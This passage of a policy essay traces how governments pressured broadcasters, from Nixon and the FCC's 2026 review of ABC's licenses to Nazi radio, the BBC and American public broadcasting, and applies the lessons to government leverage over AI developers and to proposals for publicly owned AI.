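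A duty to disclose avoids much of this trade-off. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said an employee had changed Grok's instructions without permission, and it began publishing the instructions. Users could then check what the company was telling the chatbot to say, and no official had to judge whether its views were balanced. The rule applied to Mobil's film in Bakersfield worked in much the same way. Published instructions would not reveal a bias that a developer had trained into the model, so outsiders would still need to test its answers.

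## Government pressure on broadcasters and government takeover

The rules that American regulators used against concentrated private ownership gave officials powers over broadcasters, such as granting or refusing licenses, approving or blocking mergers, and ruling on whether a program was balanced. Presidents of both parties have used these powers to influence what broadcasters said, and they rarely had to carry out a threat. Former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler said in April 2026 that the agency had not revoked a television license in 40 years (NBC Palm Springs, 2026).

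A threat can work even when the penalty is very unlikely, because the license is worth far more than any one program. Suppose a group of stations is worth $5 billion, and its owner thinks that defying the White House would add two percentage points to the chance of losing the licenses. The expected cost of defiance is

0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million

Informal government pressure can give an owner a financial reason to drop a late-night show that earns $20 million a year. Reason's *Governments Love a Media Cartel* gives the old name for such pressure, "regulation by raised eyebrow".

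### Complaints against right-wing radio

In the early 1960s, hundreds of small radio stations sold airtime to conservative preachers and commentators. In December 1961 the union leaders Walter and Victor Reuther and the lawyer Joseph Rauh sent Attorney General Robert Kennedy a memorandum on how to contain the far right. Among other steps, they suggested that the FCC encourage stations to give opponents comparable airtime for free.

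The FCC soon made that easier. In July 1963 it reminded stations that the fairness doctrine covered paid programs, and in September it ruled that a station that had sold time to one side could not refuse the other side merely because that side could not pay. That year, a committee supporting the nuclear test ban treaty used the policy to demand free airtime to answer the treaty's opponents. The Democratic National Committee did the same on a larger scale during the 1964 campaign. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, described the effort in a 1976 book. William Ruder, who had been an assistant secretary of commerce under Kennedy, told him that the strategy was "to challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until their programs cost too much to carry. By Friendly's count, the 1964 campaign sent 1,035 letters and won 1,678 hours of free time.

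No official had to threaten a particular station, because the letters cited the FCC's own policy and every owner knew that the FCC renewed licenses. The FCC ruled on only a few of the complaints, including the one that became the *Red Lion* case. The policy had a respectable purpose, which was to let listeners who had heard one side hear the other, even if no one could pay for the airtime. Some stations gave free airtime for replies, and some dropped the programs. The preacher Carl McIntire lost many of his outlets in the later 1960s, and WXUR, the station his seminary controlled, lost its license. Stations may have had other reasons to drop him, so nobody can say how much of the decline the complaints caused. But the party in power had used the existing balance policy against its critics without changing its wording.

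### Nixon and the Washington Post

On September 15, 1972, the day a grand jury indicted the Watergate burglars, President Nixon's taping system recorded him telling two aides, H. R. Haldeman and John Dean, that the *Washington Post* would have "damnable, damnable problems" because it owned a television station and would have to get the license renewed. Dean said outsiders were challenging renewals more often, as they had been since a Boston newspaper company lost its station in 1969.

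Around the start of 1973, four groups applied for the licenses of the *Post*'s two Florida stations, WJXT in Jacksonville and WPLG in Miami. The applicants included Nixon's campaign finance chairman in Florida and associates of his friend Bebe Rebozo. The tape shows what Nixon wanted, but no White House order to the challengers is known. The *Post* kept both licenses and continued reporting on Watergate. The publisher, Katharine Graham, later wrote that the defense cost more than $1 million. The company's share price fell by more than half in the following months, though the whole market was also falling.

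Nixon's staff also tried to pressure the networks through their affiliates. In a December 1972 speech, Clay Whitehead, who ran the White House telecommunications office, proposed lengthening station licenses from three years to five and giving stations more protection against challengers. He also warned stations that they would have to answer at renewal time for bias in the network news they carried. Congress did not pass the proposed bill. The FCC's 1941 network rules had also worked through the stations, but their purpose was to loosen the networks' control over stations.

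Antitrust law gave the White House another way to pressure the networks. In April 1972, the Justice Department sued all three over their control of programs, which the FCC's 1970 financial interest and syndication rules also addressed. On a tape that Reason quotes, the aide Charles Colson called the pending suit "one hell of a club". Nixon replied that he did not care about the economic gain and that "our game here is solely political." For several months in 1973, CBS stopped broadcasting instant analysis of presidential speeches, a practice that Vice President Spiro Agnew had attacked in 1969.

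### ABC's eight licenses

On January 16, 2025, four days before a new administration took office, the FCC's staff dismissed complaints about political coverage against stations owned by ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox. The staff wrote that the agency was not a "free-roving arbiter of truth in journalism". Six days later, under its new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC revived the complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC and left the one against Fox closed.

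The *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which ABC and its parent, Disney, filed in August, describes the pressure that followed. The table covers four episodes.

| Occasion | Threat | What the FCC did | What ABC changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025: the host Jimmy Kimmel's remarks about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk | Carr said companies could act on Kimmel or there would be "additional work for the FCC" | Nothing formal | Suspended the show, then restored it five days later |
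| February 2026: a Senate candidate's interview on *The View* | Carr had said that "fake news" would not qualify for the news exemption from equal time | Opened an inquiry, and later demanded staff messages and lists of political donations | Booked no candidates through mid-August and held back some video clips |
| April 2026: Kimmel's joke that the First Lady had the glow of "an expectant widow" | President Trump demanded that ABC fire him | Ordered early renewal of all eight licenses | Kept him |
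| July 2026: ABC's decision not to broadcast a presidential address live | Trump called for revoking the licenses | Carr said the license review would consider the decision | Had already chosen to stream the speech online, which it ordinarily would not have done |

This is the plaintiff's account, and ABC's case is stronger if it can show that the pressure worked. Still, a news organization gains little from admitting that it passed over guests to avoid trouble. Viewers noticed when Kimmel went off the air, but could not have known which interviews *The View* decided not to book.

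The FCC's *Order* (2026) of April 28 gave a different reason for the early review. Since 2025 the agency had been investigating whether ABC's diversity policies amounted to unlawful employment discrimination, and its rules allow it to call in a license early when that is "essential to the proper conduct of an investigation". The agency also said the review would show whether the stations were serving the public interest more broadly. In a notice a month later, the FCC (2026) described broadcasters as trustees of the airwaves and quoted a 1978 Supreme Court opinion on the scarcity of frequencies. It was thus defending its review with an opinion that upheld a rule meant to disperse ownership, the ban on newspapers buying local stations. In court, the agency argued that any effect on ABC's programs was "self-inflicted" and that the investigation should run its course, according to MediaPost's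 *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal*.

The timing counts against the FCC's explanation. It issued the order the day after Trump demanded Kimmel's firing, and ABC had by then produced thousands of pages for the discrimination inquiry. Before that week the agency had not called in a license early for more than half a century. By ABC's figures, the average time left on the eight licenses was

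(2.5 + 3.5 + 4.2 + 3 × 4.5 + 5.0 + 5.2) / 8 ≈ 4.2 years

which is more than half of an eight-year term. ABC also argued that the law forbids the FCC to grant a renewal more than 30 days before a license expires, so the review could end only in delay or a penalty.

On November 25, Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the review (Kunzelman and Bedayn, *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*, 2026). She found that ABC would probably win its retaliation claim and that early renewal proceedings could "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness" (Reason, *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses*, 2026). She refused to issue a blanket ban on other forms of pressure because ABC had not specified what future threats it expected (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026). The FCC called the injunction "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law".

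### Approving mergers

A broadcaster that wants to buy or sell stations needs the FCC's approval, which makes it easier to influence than one that only wants to keep the stations it has. In 2025 Paramount, which owned CBS, needed the agency's consent to sell itself to the film company Skydance. The FCC had revived a complaint accusing CBS of distorting a *60 Minutes* interview with Kamala Harris. In July, Paramount paid $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the interview, and later that month the FCC approved the sale.

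The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Freedom, Broadcasting, and the Public Interest* explains that the approval relied on Skydance's promise to keep an ombudsman for at least two years to hear complaints of bias. Carr said that Skydance's commitments could "root out the bias" that had damaged trust in national news. The institute, which favors deregulation, considers the revived complaint a tool for extracting those commitments. Skydance's owners may have wanted to change CBS News anyway, so the ombudsman is better evidence of the FCC's influence than later changes in the network's coverage.

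Nexstar's case is even less clear. It took Kimmel off its ABC affiliates in September 2025, while it needed a waiver of the national ownership cap to buy Tegna. Nexstar said the FCC had nothing to do with the decision, and the FCC granted the waiver six months later. Nobody has shown there was a bargain, but a company that depends on an official's discretion can act to please that official without being asked, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

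### German radio before and after January 1933

The American presidents had to work through private owners, but in Germany the state already controlled radio when Hitler became chancellor. The Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, had wanted to keep any party from controlling broadcasting. The Post Office owned the transmitters and held most of the votes in the regional broadcasting companies, and official boards oversaw political content. Radio carried little politics until about 1929, when the government began broadcasting news that favored it. The Nazis had almost no access until 1932. That year the conservative government of Franz von Papen began buying out the remaining private shareholders and put the system more firmly under national control.

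The economists Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, measured what this system did to voters. They could not simply compare people who owned radios with people who did not, because radio owners were richer and more urban. They instead estimated how strong the signal was in each place from the location and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between. A hill between a town and a transmitter weakens the signal but has little to do with the town's politics. The economists then compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with strong and weak signals, allowing for other differences between them. An example with invented numbers shows the method:

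- From 1928 to 1930 the Nazi share rises from 3 to 16 percent where reception is good and from 3 to 19 where it is poor. Radio's effect is (16 − 3) − (19 − 3) = −3 points.
- From November 1932 to March 1933 it rises from 32 to 44 percent where reception is good and from 34 to 43 where it is poor. Radio's effect is (44 − 32) − (43 − 34) = +3 points.

While the Weimar government supplied the political news on the radio, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with better reception. Hitler took office on January 30, 1933, and his party did not have to build a network or win over its owners to get on the air. "Radio and press are at our disposal," Joseph Goebbels, the party's propaganda chief, wrote in his diary on February 3. The Nazis filled the radio with their own campaign before the March 5 election, the last in which other parties could compete. In that election, better reception helped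 the Nazi vote.

The same study found that after the Nazis consolidated power, radio increased party membership and encouraged denunciations of Jews, but mainly in places with a long history of anti-Semitism. In places with little history of anti-Semitism, the broadcasts reduced support for Nazi policies.

### Control that passes to the next government

The Weimar governments used state radio to resist an extremist party, with some success, and that was also why it became so valuable to that party. Anyone who proposes a power over AI should therefore consider the worst government likely to inherit it, as well as the one that would create it. If each new government has a 10 percent chance of abusing the power, the chance that at least one of the next five does so is

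1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Even that may understate the danger, because a government that abuses such a power may use it to avoid being replaced. In the LessWrong forecast of extreme concentration, most of the risk likewise came from heads of government.

The German case has limits as a comparison. Besides radio, the Nazis had the police, street violence and, from February 28, an emergency decree that suspended civil liberties. Comparing places with good and bad reception separates radio's effect from causes that affected the whole country, but it does not show that radio decided the outcome. Private ownership of radio would not have guaranteed a different outcome either. Alfred Hugenberg, who owned newspapers, a news agency and the largest film company, led a nationalist party that allied with Hitler, and he joined Hitler's cabinet.

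In Nazi Germany, a radio transmitter sent the same program to everyone in range, so people at least knew what the government was telling the public. A government that controlled an AI assistant could give each person a different message and read the replies. No government could take over every copy of an open-weight model as quickly as the Nazis took over the transmitters, but it could seize the data centers that run models for most people.

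### Pressure on AI developers

Governments can put pressure on AI developers by buying their models, testing them and controlling their export. The clearest American case involved military procurement. In 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The terms barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. The Pentagon threatened to cancel the contract, label Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that can compel companies to serve national defense.

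Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, which discourages defense contractors from dealing with the company. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued on March 9, and on March 26 a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order under a different statute while it considered the case.

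The Pentagon had a serious argument that a military commander should not need a vendor's permission for a lawful operation, and that a company able to switch off an army's tools itself has a good deal of concentrated control. But the Pentagon could have acted on that argument by buying from another vendor. The supply-chain label also affected Anthropic's other customers, much as the FCC's review of ABC's licenses went far beyond the complaint about employment.

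Having several developers makes it harder for an official to silence or capture the whole industry at once, but OpenAI's quick agreement shows that it also makes it easier to replace a company that refuses an order. The same was true of the three television networks, none of which could be sure that the others would resist.

Export controls can stop sales of a product altogether, as they did with Anthropic's Fable model, because a developer that sells access over the internet cannot easily keep foreigners out. The Fable order may have had a sound security reason, and a later version of Fable is on the market. But the FCC's case against ABC shows why the procedure matters more than the reason. An official who can stop a product for an undisclosed danger can also stop it for a disfavored opinion. A government can also sell export permission. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the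 US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for licenses to sell them.

Testing is the least coercive of these powers because a test report does not itself prohibit anything, but officials can choose to test a model's opinions. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing center compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones and scored how often each repeated the Chinese Communist Party's version of events. That is useful to know about a foreign model, but another administration could use the same method to test American models against its own list of unacceptable statements. China already tests its own developers' chatbots this way before public release. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 requires chatbots to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set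 of permitted ones.

State officials can also pressure developers. In July 2025 the Missouri attorney general demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some of their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. These demands resemble the FCC's demands to ABC, though the attorney general had no license to withhold.

### Safeguards

A fixed rule gives officials less to bargain with than case-by-case approval. Case-by-case public interest review is to replace the fixed 39 percent ownership cap (Manfredi 2026, *FCC Killed the Broadcast TV Ownership Cap*). TechFreedom, a libertarian group, wants the FCC to bring an ordinary enforcement case if it has evidence against ABC, and to propose specific rules if it wants to give "public interest" a new meaning (*TF Opposition to Petitions to Deny ABC Renewal*, 2026). Broadcasters could then challenge the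 rules in court. ABC similarly objected that it could not comply with a standard the FCC had never announced (TV Technology, *ABC Blasts FCC Early Station Renewal Demand as `Unconstitutional Retaliation’*).

But officials can enforce a fixed rule selectively. The equal time statute is fairly precise, yet Carr has applied it to television talk shows while seeing no need to apply it to talk radio. Letting several parties enforce a rule reduces this problem. When the FCC approved Nexstar's purchase of Tegna, state officials and DirecTV could still go to court. For AI, a rule that names a test and a passing score, and that states and customers can also enforce, would leave less room for favoritism than letting the Commerce Secretary judge whether a risk is imminent.

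In 1927 Congress created a commission that no party could fill alone, and the FCC follows the same model. That safeguard is now weaker. Two of the FCC's five seats are vacant, and the remaining members are two Republicans and one Democrat, Anna Gomez, who can dissent but not win a vote. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court also ruled, six to three, that Congress may not restrict the President's power to fire the members of agencies like the Federal Trade Commission (Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026)). In his concurrence, Justice Neil Gorsuch cited the FCC's threats over Kimmel as an example of what a powerful agency could do to a business out of favor with the White House. On the same day the Court ruled that a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, had not received a proper chance to answer the charges against her before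 Trump fired her, so some protection survives there. The ruling on agencies is a serious problem for Wheeler's plan to put AI under an independent agency, because Congress could still create one but the President could probably fire its members at will.

That leaves more to the courts, whose speed varies. Anthropic won its injunction 17 days after suing. ABC won its injunction 99 days after suing and 211 days after the FCC's order, and *The View* had stopped booking candidates long before then. The FCC had argued that the trial court had no jurisdiction because Congress sends challenges to the agency's orders to the courts of appeals (motion summarized in Shridhar, 2026, *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*). If a company could sue only after a final decision, an agency could punish it indefinitely by never finishing an investigation. An AI law should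 therefore let a developer ask a court to stop retaliation before the agency's process ends. The *FRONTIER Act* allows constitutional challenges to provisional orders, which would cover retaliation for speech but not an order that was merely unfounded.

Time limits reduce government pressure only if they apply to the government's power. A short license increases the pressure, because its holder has to ask for approval more often. Over 24 years, a station with a three-year license faces renewal eight times, and one with an eight-year license faces it three times. The *FRONTIER Act* sensibly puts the time limits on the government's orders instead.

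An expiry date is a weak limit if the people who hold a power also control its renewal. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws by itself for four years. In 1937 a parliament made up entirely of Nazis and their guests renewed it. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, the Secretary of Commerce decides whether to renew the Secretary's own order, and must make a new finding to do so. Requiring a judge to approve each renewal would be a stronger limit, and it would cause little delay if the evidence of danger was good.

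## Public broadcasting and publicly owned AI

A government can offer its own service instead of regulating private owners. Britain did this with the BBC in the 1920s, the United States did it on a much smaller scale in the 1960s, and several current proposals would do it for AI. A public service gives people an alternative to private owners, but it also gives politicians some influence over its budget and leaders, and the German radio system that Hitler took over was already public.

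### The BBC's monopoly

British broadcasting began as a private monopoly. In 1922 radio manufacturers formed the British Broadcasting Company, and the Post Office let nobody else broadcast regularly. The company received a royalty on each radio sold and half of the ten-shilling license fee that every listening household had to pay. On January 1, 1927, a public body, the British Broadcasting Corporation, took its place. The design has lasted, with changes, ever since:

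- **Money.** Households paid a license fee, which the government set. The BBC carried no advertising.
- **Appointments.** The Crown appointed a board of governors on ministers' advice, and the governors chose the director-general.
- **Programs.** The governors were responsible for them, though the government kept a legal power to forbid a broadcast.

The general strike of May 1926 had already shown what this independence might mean in practice. Winston Churchill wanted the government to take over the company's transmitters. The cabinet left them with the general manager, John Reith, who broadcast some of the unions' statements but kept the Labour leader, Ramsay MacDonald, off the air. Reith wrote in his diary that ministers "know that they can trust us not to be really impartial."

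Reith credited the BBC's high standards to "the brute force of monopoly." Ronald Coase, who later criticized American frequency licensing, argued in a 1950 book that the case for the BBC's monopoly came down to a belief that listeners should hear what was good for them. Many listeners disagreed and tuned in to Radio Luxembourg, which broadcast programs and advertisements in English to Britain.

Parliament ended the BBC's television monopoly in 1954. ITV, a group of regional companies that sold advertising, went on the air in September 1955, using transmitters owned by a public authority. Within about two years it had roughly 70 percent of the viewing in homes that could receive both services.

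Competition also changed political coverage. As a public monopoly, the BBC had been timid about politics even though ministers seldom gave it orders. It had agreed not to discuss any issue that Parliament was due to debate within the next fourteen days, and it kept election campaigns out of its news. The fourteen-day rule collapsed soon after ITV began. In 1958 the ITV company Granada covered a by-election in Rochdale, and the BBC then began covering campaigns too.

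The BBC and ITV competed for viewers but not for money, because license fees funded the BBC and advertising funded ITV. The BBC could therefore lose most of its audience for a time and keep its income. Legal commercial radio did not begin in Britain until 1973.

Ministers still have ways to put pressure on the BBC. They froze the license fee at £145.50 from 2010 to 2017, while prices rose by about 15 percent, so its real value fell by

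1 − 1/1.15 ≈ 13 percent

The government also chooses the chairman and four other members of the fourteen-member board. In 2023 the chairman, Richard Sharp, resigned because he had not disclosed his part in arranging a loan guarantee for Boris Johnson, who was prime minister when Sharp got the job. The BBC's current charter expires at the end of 2027, so its funding is again up for negotiation.

### The quarter that Congress refused

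The United States began with commercial stations, and by 1934 many college and church stations had closed or lost their hours, partly because of General Order 40. One survivor was WLWL in New York, which belonged to the Paulist Fathers, an order of Catholic priests. Their superior, John Harney, asked the Senate to rewrite the broadcast map. The hearing transcript, the Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce's *Federal Communications Commission* (1934), gives the terms of his amendment:

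- Every existing license would end 90 days after the new law took effect, and the commission would reassign all frequencies, power and hours.
- A quarter of the facilities would go to educational, religious, agricultural, labor and similar nonprofit groups, and would have to be as desirable as the commercial ones.
- The nonprofit stations could sell enough airtime to support themselves, but not to make a profit.

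Harney also wanted licenses that their holders gave up to return to the commission instead of being sold. That would have kept the stations in nonprofit hands, whereas the cellular lotteries of the 1980s failed to keep licenses with small owners. But when Senator Dill asked whether the amendment divided the quarter among churches, schools and unions, Harney said he would leave that to the commission. Officials would therefore have decided which beliefs and causes got a transmitter, even though Harney was accusing the existing commission at the same hearing of discriminating against his own station.

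Senators Robert Wagner of New York and Henry Hatfield of West Virginia sponsored the proposal, which the Senate rejected 42 to 23 on May 15, 1934. Congress told the new FCC to study the idea instead. In January 1935 the FCC advised against it because it expected commercial stations to give nonprofit groups enough airtime.

### Channels without money

The FCC reserved some FM frequencies for education before it reserved television channels. Its 1952 television plan set aside 242 of roughly 2,050 channel assignments for education, or about 12 percent, half the share Harney had wanted. Commissioner Frieda Hennock had campaigned for the reservation against strong opposition from commercial broadcasters.

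The reservation kept commercial buyers away from these channels but provided no funding. Two-thirds of the channels were in the UHF band, which most television sets could not receive at the time. Eight years later, only about fifty educational stations were on the air, and many of them depended on the Ford Foundation. New York's reserved channel was UHF, so in the early 1960s a nonprofit group paid about $6 million for a commercial VHF station, which became the city's main public channel.

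The channels stayed available until funding arrived, unlike most college radio stations. But an open frequency has limited value if nobody can afford to use it.

### The Corporation for Public Broadcasting

In 1967 a commission funded by the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, proposed paying for educational television with a tax on new television sets. The money would go into a trust fund so that broadcasters would not have to ask Congress for it every year. The commission also proposed that the President appoint only half of the governing board and that those members choose the rest. Congress adopted neither proposal.

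The Public Broadcasting Act of 1967 created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), which depended on congressional appropriations. The President appointed all fifteen directors, subject to Senate approval, and no more than eight could belong to one party. The CPB could not own stations or run a network. It made grants to independent local stations, which formed the Public Broadcasting Service (PBS) for television and National Public Radio (NPR). The act barred federal officials from directing programs but required "objectivity and balance" in controversial ones, which gave critics in Congress a standard to cite in their complaints.

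President Nixon soon used public television's dependence on federal funding against it. In 1971 public television hired two network journalists he considered hostile, Sander Vanocur and Robert MacNeil. A White House memo that September recorded his wish to cut all funding for public television immediately. In June 1972 he vetoed a bill that would have authorized $155 million over two years, arguing that the CPB had become too centralized and neglected local stations. The argument had some merit, but the memo shows it was not his main reason.

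The CPB's president and chairman left, Nixon's appointees gained control, and in early 1973 the board moved to stop paying for most public affairs programs. The stations resisted, and that summer PBS broadcast the Senate's Watergate hearings. To prevent a repeat, Congress from 1975 authorized money for several years at a time and began appropriating it two years ahead, so that a president angry about current programs would have trouble cutting that year's budget.

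Appointments remained a problem. Kenneth Tomlinson, who became chairman of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) in 2003, secretly paid a consultant to record the political leanings of guests on a program he disliked. He left the board in 2005, just before the CPB's inspector general reported that he had broken the corporation's rules.

### The withdrawal of 2025

In April 2025 President Trump tried to remove three of the CPB's five remaining directors, who resisted in court. In May he ordered the corporation to stop funding NPR and PBS because of what he called biased coverage. In July Congress canceled about $1.1 billion that it had already appropriated for the next two years. The Senate vote was 51 to 48, under a special procedure for canceling appropriations that rules out a filibuster and so requires only a simple majority. The advance funding that had protected the CPB from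 a hostile president could not protect it when the president and Congress acted together.

The CPB had been receiving $535 million a year, or about $1.60 per American. Most of the money went to some 1,500 local stations, and the loss affected them unequally. A station in a large city might get a tenth of its income from the CPB, while KYUK in Bethel, Alaska, got about 70 percent. The CPB dismissed most of its staff that fall, and in January 2026 its board voted to dissolve it.

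Most stations stayed on the air. Donations rose, and foundations set up a fund for the stations most at risk. PBS cut its budget by about a fifth. The nonprofit that ran New Jersey's public television network decided to stop running it when its contract ended in mid-2026, and Arkansas's state network voted to drop PBS because it could no longer afford the dues.

Separate ownership helped American public broadcasting survive, since closing the Corporation for Public Broadcasting could not close 1,500 separately owned stations. The BBC is a single organization and would be much easier to take over whole, but its independent revenue makes it harder to shut down. Neither the United States nor Britain combined dispersed ownership with independent revenue.

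### Whether public media inform citizens

Timothy Neff and Victor Pickard compared 33 countries in a 2021 article and found that those that scored high on an index of democracy usually had well-funded, legally protected public broadcasters. The United States spent about $3 per person on public media, including state and local money, compared with about $80 in Britain and $140 in Germany.

The correlation between democracy and good public media does not establish which one causes the other. Rich and stable democracies can afford public broadcasters and are more likely to let them operate independently, so democracy may produce good public media as much as the reverse.

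In a 2009 article, James Curran and colleagues reported more direct evidence from surveys of about 1,000 people in each of four countries. Roughly 80 percent of Danes and Finns could identify the Kyoto Protocol as a climate treaty, compared with 60 percent of Britons and fewer than 40 percent of Americans. Television in Denmark and Finland carried more public affairs programs and foreign news. But the two countries also differ from the United States in schooling, size and distance from their neighbors.

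Comparing viewers within one country removes those differences but leaves another problem, because people choose what to watch. Suppose news has no effect at all, and people interested in politics score 70 on a quiz while everyone else scores 40. If 80 percent of the public channel's viewers are interested, and 30 percent of the commercial channel's viewers are, the averages are

0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64

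0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 49

The public channel appears to teach its viewers 15 points' worth of politics, though it taught them nothing.

In a 2013 article on Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan, Norway and South Korea, Stuart Soroka and colleagues matched people who watched public news with commercial news viewers of similar education, political interest and other characteristics. Public news viewers still knew more in most of the countries, and the advantage was larger where the broadcaster was more independent and relied more on public money. Matching can only account for traits the survey recorded, so some of the advantage may still reflect the kind of person who chooses public news.

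In the early 1980s, Silvio Berlusconi's private entertainment channels reached some Italian towns years before others, partly because of where the transmitters happened to be, so this difference in access did not depend on viewers' choices. Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei found in a 2019 article that Berlusconi's party did about one percentage point better in 1994 in the towns that got the channels early, and that people who had watched as children were less interested in civic life as adults. This makes it more plausible that a country's mix of programs affects its politics, though it does not directly measure the value of public news.

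In another Italian study, published in 2012, Durante and Brian Knight found that the main public news program gave more time to the right after Berlusconi's coalition took office in 2001. Some left-leaning viewers switched to another public channel that had changed less. The evidence therefore supports public media with secure funding and independent editors, since public ownership alone can give a government control of another channel.

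### Publicly owned AI today

*An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) defines public AI as AI models that the public can use and that public bodies fund, supply and govern. In September 2025, for example, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, and published its weights, training data and methods. The model was useful for research and for languages that companies neglect, but it was much less capable than frontier models.

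Other governments supply chips to researchers. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia processors, each roughly equivalent to an H100. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of that year:

5,448 / 5,000,000 ≈ 0.1 percent

The American program, the National AI Research Resource, has operated as a pilot since 2024 and relies partly on computing time that Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies donate. This reliance makes it a weak check on those companies.

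Several plans would go much further. They differ in who would pay, who would be in charge and how close to the frontier they could stay.

| Plan | Who would pay each year | Who would choose the leaders | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| American public option | Taxpayers, through Congress | A federal agency | Behind, perhaps by less if it adopts others' open models |
| British AI Corporation | Users and public agencies that buy its services | Not specified | Well behind at first |
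| Single allied project | Member governments and companies | Mainly the US government | At the frontier |
| Senator Sanders's equity transfer | No yearly cost; companies hand over stock once | The President and Senate, from a list by Congress | At the frontier, if investors keep paying |
| OpenAI's offered stake | No yearly cost | Undecided | Unchanged |
| Purpose trusts | The companies, from their own income | Whoever the trust documents name | Depends on the company |

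### A public option for AI

A public option is a publicly funded service offered alongside private ones. In 2023, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argued for an American public option for AI in *Build AI by the People, for the People*, published on Schneier on Security. They wanted federal agencies to build models that any small business or nonprofit could use. The government would need to control how the models were designed and trained, but it would not need its own chip factories or data centers. They rejected licensing companies' models, though it would be cheaper, because officials would have little insight into how those models worked.

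Schneier argued in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024) that a public model should counterbalance private ones rather than replace them. It would set a minimum standard of price, quality and ethics that companies would have to match. ITV and the BBC affected each other in a similar way, but only because viewers found both worth watching. Vincent and colleagues warn that public AI risks irrelevance unless it is roughly competitive.

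Rising costs have made the 2023 proposal harder to fund. Schneier and Nathan Sanders estimated then that training a competitive model would cost more than $100 million. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $109 million a day on compute. The CPB's entire annual appropriation would have covered five days of that spending.

A public service could avoid most training costs by running other developers' open-weight models, an option Vincent and colleagues allow for. It would still have to pay for computing time. If serving one regular user cost $2 a month and 50 million people signed up, the yearly bill would be

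50,000,000 × $2 × 12 = $1.2 billion

which is more than twice what the CPB received. That is affordable for a large government, but the bill would rise with the service's popularity, and Congress would have to approve it. Users would also depend on developers continuing to publish good weights.

A public model that trailed the frontier would hold down prices for ordinary tasks, as companies' open-weight models do, but it could not match a far more capable private system. Vincent and colleagues also see a benefit for regulation, since officials who build and run models learn things that help them regulate private ones.

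In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (August 2026) proposed a faster way for the government to get a frontier model. A crash would lower the companies' price, and a government purchase could keep Google or Microsoft from absorbing them. But the purchase would also put two of the leading developers under one owner with the power to regulate the rest. It would concentrate power less if the government bought only one company, or resold the two separately within a fixed time.

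### A BBC for AI

The think tank Chatham House has published a proposal for a British AI Corporation modeled loosely on the BBC. Its charter would commit it to fairness, honesty and creativity. It would start with about £250 million and preferential access to public computing resources, then fund itself mainly through income from use of its products. It would compete for government contracts, pay museums and libraries for their data, and switch off or raise the price of functions that it found were making work less fair.

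The proposal cites the early BBC's cut of each radio sale, which gave it a reason to make programs that people wanted. But that income went to the manufacturers' company of 1922. The public corporation that earned the BBC its reputation was funded by the license fee, which every household with a radio paid whether or not it liked the programs. An AI corporation paid by usage would have to please customers every month and would lose money whenever it discouraged a popular but harmful use.

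Britain's Channel 4, which Chatham House also mentions, is a closer model. It has been publicly owned since 1982, earns its money from advertising and buys its programs from independent producers, which spreads work among many small companies. A public AI corporation could likewise buy from small developers and build tools for moving data from one company's model to another. This would weaken the leading companies' hold on customers without the corporation having to match their best systems.

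The corporation could not match labs like Anthropic on its starting budget. At about $1.30 to the pound, £250 million is $325 million, or three days of Anthropic's compute spending. Even the BBC's whole license fee income, about £3.8 billion a year, would last only about six weeks at that rate. The corporation would be small enough to pose little danger of a new monopoly, but it would need protection from ministers, and the proposal does not specify who would appoint its board. That choice would affect the corporation's reputation, since the proposal cites a poll in which only 14 percent of the British public trusted the government to regulate AI responsibly.

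### A single allied project

A public project would need to pool many countries' money to stay at the frontier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and the leading companies, with data centers in the United States under American security. The plan is based on the expectation that within a decade frontier training runs will cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and the computer clusters for them about ten times as much.

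Belfield compares the partnership with the F-35 fighter program, in which allies' contributions determined how much technology and work they received. He concedes that the program is notorious for delays and cost overruns. He then ranks three ways to build advanced AI by seven criteria:

- Private projects come first only on feasibility. They come last on legitimacy, security and safety.
- A national project comes first on security but last on peacefulness, on avoiding an arms race and on resistance to misuse.
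- The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility.

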